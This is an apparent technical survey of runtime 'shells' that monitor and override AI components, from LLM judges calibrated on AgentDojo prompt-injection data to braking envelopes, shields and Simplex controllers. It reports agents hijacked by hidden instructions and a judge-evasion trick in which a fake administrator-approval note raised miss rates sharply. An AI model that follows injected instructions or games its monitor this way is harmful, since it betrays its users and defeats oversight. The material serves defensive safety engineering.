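A shop might want a guarantee that no more than 5% of violations get through. Ray chooses the threshold with conformal calibration, a standard statistical method. An engineer collects *n* known violations and has the judge score them. For a target miss rate δ on a single action, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down.

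With 19 violations and a 5% target, the position is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the shell blocks everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known violation. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most one time in 20. With 18 violations, the position is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so the shell can meet the target only by blocking every action.

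Longer sessions need much more data. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-action session below 5%, this method divides the target by 20, which raises the smallest usable sample to 399 violations. Engineers can avoid the division by calibrating on whole sessions, if the recorded sessions are typical of future ones. In both versions, the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration samples and assumes that future violations resemble the collected ones.

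Ray tested the method on 23 judges, using 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while attackers try to hijack them with hidden instructions. The judges' AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random violation above a random compliant item, ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. Ray used half of the violations, 17 or 18, for calibration and the rest for testing. With so few calibration examples, every judge ended up blocking everything at a 5% target.

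Looser targets gave usable thresholds, but these often blocked many compliant requests. At the 10% target, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with an AUC of 0.81, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant requests. At the 20% target it missed 13.8% of violations, though the true figure could have been as high as 26.4%.

A well-designed shell would probably achieve better results than these. Each judge received a single line of instruction without the surrounding conversation, and some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests when read alone. On a separate set of 60 hand-labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. Stronger models should also do better, since most of those tested were small or already old by late 2026. But a stronger judge would still have blocked everything at the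 5% target, because that result came from the number of examples, not the quality of the judge.

Attackers can also cause errors by changing the text that the judge reads. Ray added a short note to each of the 35 violations saying that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, misses clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The data were inconclusive for the other three judges, including two Claude models whose misses fell slightly.

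Ray's formula raises the guarantee's bound by the attack's largest possible increase in the miss rate, multiplied by the number of actions in the session. For a five-action session with a 10% target, an increase of 20 percentage points per action raises the bound to 110%, which guarantees nothing. The attack doesn't affect the spending cap or the revocation rule, because the shell checks them without reading the text.

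### Why logs can mislead

Calibration takes the agent's proposals as given, but an agent usually tries something else after the shell refuses a proposal. Ray uses a small example to show why recorded sessions may not reveal what the agent will try. Two agents behave identically until they are blocked. After a block, one stops, while the other makes a new proposal that may be a violation. The second agent therefore needs more blocking to reach the same level of safety, but logs from sessions without a shell cannot be used to tell the two apart.

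A shell may also need to remember what it has already blocked. In another of Ray's models, the agent gets one retry, and the retry is much more likely to be a violation if the first proposal had a high score. To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, a shell that remembered the first score had to block an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per session. A shell that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

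Ray then ran a 7-billion-parameter agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions under each of three conditions:

| Shell's judge | Share of calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, high threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter shell prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks where no attack succeeded even without a shell, the stricter shell still cut the completion rate from 26% to 16%. With the lighter shell, attacks fell from 45 to 30, a drop too small to rule out chance.

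A second run of 389 sessions compared the same tasks and attacks with and without a shell. The stricter shell prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. With the lighter shell, the figures were 29 and 22. Blocking one call changed what the agent did next, and sometimes that led to a successful attack. Developers therefore have to test a judge with the agent running, because its scores on recorded proposals don't show these effects.

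### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

When a guarantee depends on a fallible judge or an unpredictable agent, an engineer can write the chance of failure into the contract. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) attaches a probability distribution to the inputs the component does not control. A customer can then ask a supplier for a component that satisfies the contract in 90% of runs when the inputs follow this distribution.

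Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework for language-model agents, divides the rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, from which it may recover. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the full definition. The soft score at each step is the fraction of soft rules that the agent is keeping. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if two statements are each true with probability at least p, given that the contract's preconditions held at the start:

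- The agent keeps every hard rule at every step of the session.
- Whenever the soft score falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

A refund agent with ten soft rules about tone and record-keeping might have a contract with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent breaks one soft rule, its score is 0.9, which is within the tolerance δ. If it breaks two, its score is 0.8 and it has three steps to recover. A refund above the hard limit fails the session at once. At least 95% of sessions must pass the hard test, and at least 95% must pass the soft one.

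Other publications describe the three numbers differently. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats δ as a limit on how far the agent's behaviour drifts, and other authors have read 1 − δ as a level of statistical confidence. Two developers who quote the same three numbers may therefore promise different things.

Estimating p to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 184 sessions under a standard formula for samples of fixed size, and estimating it to within 1 point takes 18,445. Bhardwaj and colleagues also describe sequential tests, which examine results as they arrive and usually need far fewer sessions.

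### Three layers and the chain rule

A system often has several guarantees of this kind, and its owner wants to know how safe the whole system is. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the shell by when the necessary facts become available. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents, check on them and bring water if needed.

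Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions. It cancels the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

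Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least these three stages, because no check can use information that does not exist yet. The point about timing is sound, but the claim of necessity is weaker than it looks, because they count a single component that makes the checks one after another as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it cannot be a counterexample. Their best reason for making the boundaries visible is that engineers can then test each layer and estimate its reliability separately.

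The chain rule of probability combines the layers. Writing U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold, it gives

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

Suppose the user layer's guarantee holds for 95% of tasks, the operational guarantee holds for 98% of those tasks, and the functional guarantee holds for 99% of the tasks where the first two hold. The whole system is then safe on 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 92.2% of tasks. The formula is exact and doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because each later rate covers only the tasks where the earlier guarantees hold.

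Those conditional rates are hard to obtain. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, which violates the assumptions of the usual statistical methods, and replacing the model means measuring all the rates again. Bensalem and colleagues regard their formulas as targets for certification, not yet as usable certificates.

### Why assuming independence fails

Multiplying separate measurements of each component, as engineers often do, is correct only if the components fail independently, and two copies of one language model don't. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly. Once the models differed, using models from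 different companies made no detectable difference.

To see the effect, take two components that each keep their contract on 90% of tasks, and suppose that their failures overlap as much as in that experiment:

| | Independent failures | 90% overlap | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their contracts | 81% | 89.5% | 80–90% |
| Both fail | 1% | 9.5% | 0–10% |

If the system needs both components to work, as the robot needs all three of its layers, multiplying gives a success rate of 81%, which is too pessimistic when failures overlap. If the second component is there to catch the first one's mistakes, harm occurs only when both fail. Multiplying then gives a risk of 1%, but the actual risk is nearly ten times as high. This applies to a shell whose judge is the same model as the agent. The overlap depends on how often the components fail, so the table shows only how large the effect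 can be. The effect may be smaller in a group of three agents that needs two to succeed. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, the failure rate rises from about 34% under independence to about 37%.

An engineer can calculate the worst case from the separate success rates without assuming anything about how failures coincide. For *m* components that must all work, the lowest possible success rate is the sum of their rates minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. Layers with rates of 95%, 96% and 97% give at least 88%, which is still informative, but four components at 75% give a lower bound of zero. Another common remedy is to fit a statistical model of how failures coincide, but Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can be worse. If the model overestimates the success rate, more data only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

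The simplest solution is to run the whole system on typical tasks and count the successes. When that isn't possible, Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often pairs and larger groups of components succeed on the same tasks, then calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, this guaranteed minimum was 24.6% using data on single components and pairs, and 41.2% after adding data on groups of three. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of task, model versions and arrangement of agents that the engineers measured.

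## Working out what the AI must keep to so that the shell can still rescue the system

The contract has to keep the car within the recoverable states, those from which the shell can still prevent a collision. A rule that only forbids hitting the obstacle is not enough, because the car can leave those states before it breaks the rule. An engineer must therefore work out which states are recoverable and forbid every action that leads out of them.

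### The braking calculation

Suppose the obstacle stands still at a distance d, the car's speed is v, the shell can brake at b = 6 m/s², and it checks the network's output every T = 0.5 seconds. A car that brakes at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) metres before it stops. The state is therefore recoverable when

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 20 m/s this distance is 33.3 metres. The shell can't wait until the gap has shrunk to that, because the network's next action will run for half a second before the next check. With acceleration a, the car travels vT + aT²/2 in that time and reaches the speed v + aT. The shell allows the action only if there is still room to brake from the new speed:

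d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The formula also covers braking, as long as the car does not come to a stop within the interval. At 20 m/s it gives these requirements:

| Proposed action | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from that speed | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 36.75 m | 47.0 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
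| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 25.5 m | 34.9 m |
| Brake fully at 6 m/s² | 9.25 m | 17 m/s | 24.1 m | 33.3 m |

With a gap of 45 metres, the shell blocks the acceleration but lets the car hold its speed. Half a second later the gap is 35 metres and the car must brake. The network can still vary the braking a little, since 5 m/s² is enough. If it outputs anything much gentler, the shell brakes fully and the car stops 1.7 metres short of the obstacle.

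The rule keeps the car safe on a trip of any length, because a car that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. The rule allows only actions that end in a recoverable state. These actions also pass only through recoverable states on the way, so the car is still in one if a check comes early. During full braking, the gap and the braking distance v²/(2b) both shrink at v metres per second, so the gap stays at least as large as the braking distance until the car stops.

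The same two formulas govern the standard example in *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), a train that must stop before the end of its assigned stretch of track. In the car's contract, the guarantee is the second inequality. The assumptions are that the obstacle stays still, the measurements of d and v are right, a check comes at least every T seconds, and the brakes deliver at least b.

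### When the brakes are weaker than the contract assumes

Suppose the road is wet and full braking achieves only 5 m/s², while the shell still calculates with 6. At 45 metres from the obstacle, the shell lets the car hold its speed, as before. At 35 metres it brakes fully, but the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The network kept its guarantee throughout. With the correct value, the shell would have required 50 metres to let the car hold its speed, so it would have braked at 45, in time to stop. In this sequence, the car collides if its true braking rate is below about 5.7 m/s².

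An engineer can protect against this by choosing a low value of b, but the car must then drive more cautiously than necessary on every dry day. With b = 4 m/s², holding 20 m/s requires a gap of 60 metres.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shell start with cautious bounds and tighten them while the system runs. In the paper's train example, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown numbers. The shell keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies only on the braking that these bounds guarantee. If full braking commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the bounds are 0.8 and 0.3, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.8 × 6 − 0.3 = 4.5 m/s², and the braking distance from 20 m/s is 44.4 metres. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration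 rises to 5.6 m/s² and the distance falls to 35.7 metres.

The engineer proves the braking formula once, for all values of the bounds. The proof must show that better knowledge never makes the shell forbid a state it had accepted. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic and depends on a correct description of the noise. Feng and colleagues also treat a train on track of unknown slope, where a measurement is most informative near the place the train took it. Their shell therefore loosens the bound as the train moves on, at a rate set by how quickly the slope's effect can change.

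### Recoverable states as the winning positions of a game

A car facing an obstacle has one obviously best rescue action, but other systems have several, and the right one depends on what the surroundings do next. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the recoverable states by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings, which may do anything the engineer's model allows. A state is recoverable if the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. Game theorists call the set of such states the winning region.

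One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The computation starts with every state in which no rule has been broken. It removes a state if, for every valve setting the controller could choose, some permitted flow could lead to a broken rule. It then repeats this step, treating the removed states as broken too, until a round removes nothing. With finitely many states this always ends, and the remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the region.

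For the tank, the game has 602 states. The finished shield won't let the program open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres in the tank, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may reopen. Both limits follow from the flow rates and the three-second rule, so nobody had to write them into the specification.

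Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action would create a risk of a violation that no later choice could remove. A more permissive shield would therefore need a more precise model. The model serves as the contract's assumption. If the environment makes a move that the model excludes, such as an inflow of 3 litres per second, the game counts as a win for the controller, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

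The main obstacle is the size of a shield computed in advance, which, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, has to store whether each action is allowed in every reachable state. Some designs instead analyse only the next few steps while the system is running. These have no guaranteed limit on computing time, so they suit systems that can wait for the analysis to finish. With continuous quantities such as position and speed, no general method can compute the most permissive shield. Engineers then have to restrict themselves to simpler physics or accept a shield that blocks more than necessary.

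### Control envelopes

The braking formula avoids the problem of size because one inequality covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance. A control envelope extends this idea to a whole controller. It is a program that lists the possible actions and the condition under which the controller may take each one. An engineer proves the envelope safe once, and the proof covers every controller that stays inside it, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

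The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language that combines program steps with the differential equations of motion. A typical statement in it is

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Here Ctrl is the envelope, Plant is the physics up to the next check, and the star means any number of repetitions. The statement is true if every run that starts in a state satisfying Init is safe at all times. For the train, Init includes the requirement that the remaining track is longer than the braking distance.

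Listing the actions and the physics is fairly easy, but finding the conditions is hard, and Kabra and colleagues report that most first designs fail verification. Their tool, CESAR, automatically finds the conditions, which the engineer leaves blank. It sets up a game between the controller and its surroundings. The game has no last round, so CESAR can't solve it directly. It first finds the states from which the controller could stay safe by choosing one action and keeping to it forever. For the train, that action is braking, and solving the equations of motion gives the braking distance. CESAR then calculates when one interval of acceleration is certain to end in such a state, which gives the longer formula.

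Keeping to one action is not always enough. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can only move left or down, at a fixed speed. A robot in the horizontal part has to go left and then turn down at the corner, before it reaches a dead end. If the tool allows one change of action, the horizontal part becomes recoverable too, but only if the corridor is wider than the distance the robot covers between two checks. Otherwise the robot might pass the corner before it can turn, so a slower shell can put the whole horizontal part off limits.

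CESAR solved eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the eight envelopes were the most permissive possible. In the other two, the equations of motion had no simple solution, so CESAR had to approximate. The time for one of the algebraic steps can grow doubly exponentially with the complexity of the problem, so CESAR still can't handle large systems.

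CESAR handles only repeated choices from a short list of actions under a rule that must always hold. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to games in which the surroundings also make choices, such as another car braking or accelerating. The goal can include reaching a destination as well as avoiding harm, in which case the envelope must allow detours without letting the controller postpone its arrival forever. The method attaches a formula to each decision point that describes the states from which the controller can still win, and a shell can quickly check an action against these formulas.

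### A neural network on the highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies control envelopes to a neural network that drives a car on a single-lane highway. The obstacle is another car, which may brake or accelerate at any moment within known limits.

The main change is that the contract now contains two braking rates. The shell has to assume that the car in front can brake as hard as is physically possible, while counting only on guaranteed braking for its own car. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the network's car is guaranteed only 6 m/s². The front car could stop within 25 metres and the car behind needs 33.3, so the state is recoverable only if the gap between them is more than 8.3 metres. The car behind needs another 10 metres to hold its speed until the next check. If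 the shell wrongly assumed that both cars brake equally well, it would accept a gap of little more than 10 metres instead of 18.3.

The condition distinguishes three cases:

- If the network brakes at least as hard as the guaranteed rate, the shell still calculates with the guaranteed rate, because the extra braking might not last.
- If it brakes more gently but the car will stop before the next check, the shell uses the actual rate.
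- In every other case, the car must be able to begin guaranteed braking at the next check and still stop in time. This is the calculation for the stationary obstacle, with the front car's stopping point in place of the obstacle.

Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car obeying this condition never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts. A similar proof covers a faster car approaching from behind. The time between checks may vary up to T, and the braking force may vary within its limits. Each of the two main proofs has more than 20,000 elementary steps, which the prover checks in about 15 seconds. Another tool, ModelPlex, turns the proved envelope into an arithmetic test that a shell can apply to each of the network's outputs.

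A further test used a network trained in a public driving simulator. In 1,000 runs that began in recoverable states, the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car could brake only as hard as it was guaranteed to. The network crashed in 99.6% of the runs without a shell and in none with one, whether the shell replaced unsafe actions with the fallback or with the network's next-best safe action. The average score for driving performance rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Apparently, training had not prepared the network for emergency stops, because cars in the simulator rarely make them.

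A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but this was little evidence that it kept the contract. Prebet and colleagues then searched systematically for recoverable states in which the network would choose a forbidden action, and found 11,059 regions of such states. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes under the simulator's ordinary traffic.

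The proof covers the written specification, but the simulator did not always match it. In the simulator's original setting, the "brake" command only lowered the car's target speed by one step, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to train their networks with direct braking commands before the contract applied.

### Generating assumptions about a perception network

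The braking contract assumes that the measurements of d and v are correct. When a neural network estimates them from camera images, this assumption needs its own contract, and it is hard to say how accurate the network has to be.

An early approach, described in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), proved facts about the network itself. It groups similar training inputs into regions and checks that the network gives the same answer throughout each region. For a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, the method established 177 regions, though for 52 of them it only ruled out particular wrong answers. Inputs outside the regions have no guarantee, so the system needs a run-time guard that recognises them and takes a fail-safe action. The method also does not determine which answers the rest of the system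 needs in order to stay safe.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues start from that question in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a plane that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A simple controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

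The method models the controller and the plane's movement but not the network, whose estimates can take any values, however wrong. An algorithm then removes every sequence of estimates that could lead the plane off the taxiway. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which permits every network that would keep the plane safe and excludes all others.

The assumption allows harmless mistakes. The network can give nine possible estimates, combining three bands for position with three for heading. If the plane is far to the right and pointing further right, it has to turn left at once. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so the network may give any of those three, although two are wrong. Developers can use such rules to test a network on labelled images without requiring perfect accuracy.

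During operation the shell has no access to the plane's true position, so it needs a version of the assumption that uses only the estimates. This version is stricter in general, but it is small, with 7 states for the nine estimates. The algorithm produced it in under a tenth of a second. For 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to produce.

A check on the estimates alone can protect the plane even if all the estimates are wrong, because the estimates determine the controller's commands, and in this model the commands fully determine how the plane moves. A shell that knows the starting position can therefore work out where the plane is. The 7 states correspond to the combinations of position and heading that the plane can safely reach. The guarantee depends on the model of the plane's movement being accurate, so a gust of wind that pushed the plane sideways would invalidate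 it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images to estimate how often the check would interrupt the plane. With both versions of the network they examined, an interruption became almost certain as the trip grew longer, though much more slowly with the more accurate version. The shell can thus guarantee safety with a poor network, but the plane will seldom finish a long trip.

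### One safety rule divided among several agents

When several AI components act at once, whether one component's action takes the system out of the recoverable states can depend on what the others do. A single shell that receives every proposed action can check the combination. If each component has its own shell and the shells can't communicate, each shell's design must specify in advance what it can assume about the others.

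Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe combination is both choosing 1, and the team does best when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. A shell that must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does can never permit a 1, so both agents must choose 0. If agent 2's contract requires it always to choose 0, agent 1's shell can permit either choice, and the team can reach its best result.

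The promise is reliable because agent 2's shell enforces it. Agent 1 is depending on another shell and never on another AI.

Contracts that rely on one another risk circular reasoning. "Agent 1 is safe because agent 2 keeps its contract, and agent 2 keeps its contract because agent 1 does" proves nothing. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by certifying the whole set of contracts together. The contracts must jointly imply the shared safety rule. There must also be a region of states that includes the starting state and that the agents can always stay inside. In each state of the region, every agent must have its own non-empty list of permitted actions, and any combination of choices from these lists must lead to a state in the region. The computation finds this region by striking out states round by round, as it did for the water tank. The proof then works forward in time. The agents start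 inside the region and each step keeps them there, so no agent ever breaks its contract, even though the contracts depend on one another.

In the Pressure Plate benchmark, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without contracts, the runner's shell has to allow for the possibility that a holder might leave its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways and the team can't finish its task. The certified contract obliges each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal. The runner can then go through, and its own contract is the original safety rule.

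Before training begins, a program searches for such contracts by trying combinations of short formulas. In the largest environments, it examined up to 12,001 combinations and certified up to 390. During training, a selection method tries different certified contracts and favours those under which the team earns more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee also holds during learning. A stricter contract can be better than the one with the longest lists of permitted actions, because it can make it easier for the agents to coordinate.

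Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. In three of them, including Pressure Plate, no set of independent shells could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where ordinary independent shells were possible, the contracts gave higher rewards than those shells did, close to the rewards from a single shell and controller in charge of all the agents. However, the search covers only short formulas, and the agents can reach their best safe behaviour only if one of the certified contracts permits it. Each shell must also be able to determine its own agent's list from what that agent has observed. For example, if the runner's shell could not determine whether the runner had reached a doorway, it might be unable to select the right list.

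## What the shell does when the AI breaks a rule

When the shell finds a forbidden action, it has to supply an alternative. A car keeps moving if its planned action is blocked, and a refund agent still has a customer waiting. Responses range from removing the forbidden option before the AI makes its choice to calling in a person.

### Offering the AI only permitted actions

The shell can also act before the AI does, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding. At every step, whether or not the AI has broken a rule, the shell lists the actions that keep the system in the recoverable states, and the AI picks one. In the braking example with a gap of 45 metres, the list would include holding speed and braking but not accelerating at 2 m/s². The list is never empty as long as the surroundings behave as modelled.

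The AI's developers have to build it to accept a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. A finished network that outputs a single number for the accelerator can't use such a list. For language models, the equivalent is to restrict the text as the model writes it. Xiao and colleagues' Agent-C system checks rules about the order of actions during generation, and needs control over each token, or word fragment, the model outputs. A shop that rents its model from another company may not have that control, but it can still hide the refund tool until an approval is on record. The shell also has to check the AI's choice, because an untrusted component might choose something that isn't on the list.

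### Replacing a forbidden action

In post-posed shielding, the AI chooses an action first. If the action is forbidden, the shell replaces it with a permitted one; otherwise, the shell passes it on. This works with an already trained network, and the network needs no information about the shell.

In the basic design, the substitute can be any permitted action, so it may have little in common with the AI's choice. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI rank several actions. The shell takes the highest-ranked permitted action and makes its own choice only if every ranked action is forbidden. At 45 metres, if the network ranks accelerating first and holding speed second, the shell would hold speed, whereas the basic design might brake.

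The shell can be very small. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present Aegis, a tool that writes shields as programs of a few lines. One of them protects a quadcopter. From the tilt η and its rate of change ω, it calculates a command of its own,

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω,

and uses κ in place of the network's command whenever the two differ by more than 0.59. With η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.5. A network command of −0.9 passes, but the shield replaces a command of 0.3. Aegis verifies that the formula for κ is safe on its own and then searches for the threshold that causes the fewest needless interventions.

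This shield never calculates where the network's command would lead, so it can replace a command that is harmless but unusual. Still, on eight control systems, Aegis's shields corrected every unsafe command and intervened 1.5 times less often on average than the shields of an earlier method, which predict the next state and test it with a long polynomial. They also reduced the extra computing time by a factor of 2.2 and the extra memory by a factor of 3.9. Shi and colleagues tried replacing the networks with the shields and concluded that the systems need both the network and the shield to run safely and stably.

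### What too much caution costs

A minimally interfering shield, like the one for the water tank, overrules the AI only when necessary for safety. Any further intervention reduces performance without making the system safer. Shi and colleagues note that unnecessary corrections can make a system less stable, so it takes longer to settle after a disturbance.

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues measured how a rule-based enforcer affected a car's progress. They added the enforcer to two kinds of driving network. The normal kind had learned from rewards for speed and penalties for crashes, while the adversarial kind had learned from rewards for crashing. They ran each of 24 configurations 50 times, for up to 100 simulated seconds per run. The networks crashed in 210 of the 400 runs without the enforcer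 and in one of the 800 runs with it.

On a single-lane road with one decision per second, the results were:

| Network | Enforcer's rule | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| Normal | Brake within the worst-case distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Normal | Brake within the current safe distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Normal | The same, and speed up when far behind | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
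| Adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Adversarial | Brake within the worst-case distance | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Adversarial | Brake within the current safe distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |

The worst-case distance is calculated as if the enforcer's own car were at top speed and the car in front were standing still. With the normal network, this rule had no crashes to prevent, and it cut the distance travelled by 92%. It still changed fewer decisions than the milder rule, because it slowed the car until the car in front was out of view. The enforcer is inactive when it sees no car ahead, and the network then slowed the car to a stop by itself. Designers therefore have to measure how much of the task gets done, because a count of interventions can be misleading.

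With the adversarial network, the car was safe, but the enforcer changed more than half of the network's decisions.

The only crash with the enforcer happened on a three-lane road with the adversarial network. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and cars in other lanes filled that list, so the vehicle ahead in the car's own lane didn't appear until it was very close. With two decisions per second, the same combination had no crashes in 100 runs.

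Bombarda and colleagues also used a program that proves properties of formal models to show that the enforcer orders the car to slow down whenever the gap is too short. The evidence that slowing down is enough to prevent a crash comes from the simulations, not the proof. In the three-lane version, moving into a free right lane takes priority over braking, and whether the lane counts as free depends only on the vehicles ahead.

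### Handing control to a simpler controller

Some systems need more than a single corrected action. In the Simplex design, a monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller until the danger has passed. Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. Engineers first used Simplex in the 1990s to try out new controllers on running systems.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the architecture on two machines. One was a pendulum whose rod turns freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and a small neural network had to keep the rod upright. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and rod, written together as x, into one number, xᵀPx. The engineers chose the matrix P so that the trusted controller can still restore the rod's balance whenever this number is below 1. If the number reaches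 1, the trusted controller takes over, and the network regains control only when the number has fallen below 0.1. With a single threshold, control could keep switching back and forth. In the published run, the rod began to lose its balance after a push while the network was in control, the trusted controller restored it, and the network resumed.

The monitor also switches if the network takes more than 4 milliseconds to respond. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, which leaves little margin.

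Nesti and colleagues point out that one bad command could in principle move the rod from a recoverable state to one that the trusted controller can't recover from. Their monitor checks the rod's current state, whereas the braking shell calculates where the car will be at the next check. They left out this kind of prediction because the computer had little time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable states was very cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

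The second machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through corridors. Its shell used distances from a laser scanner to detect obstacles in three zones around the rover. The shell limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second for an obstacle in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second for one in the middle zone. For an obstacle in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a human operator released it. The network ran on the same computer as the shell but in a separate virtual machine, with no direct access to the motors.

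When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the shell triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved along the corridor but reached the end without a safety stop, because the shell kept capping its speed. These are individual runs, so they don't establish a failure rate. The side zones also have a weakness. Nesti and colleagues made them small to avoid constant stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, which the simulated attack removed.

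### Slowing down before stopping

An aircraft on a runway needs more options than fully trusting the network or coming to a complete stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration whose safety requirements included avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins Aerospace and its partners built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

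A network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line, and this estimate guided the steering. Three monitors made their own estimates, one from GPS, one from conventional image processing and one from motion sensors. The shell relied on whichever monitor had the highest confidence and commanded normal speed, slow or halt. Going slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft may not have to stop. A fourth monitor compared the camera's input with the training data and helped the shell decide when the aircraft could resume after an intervention.

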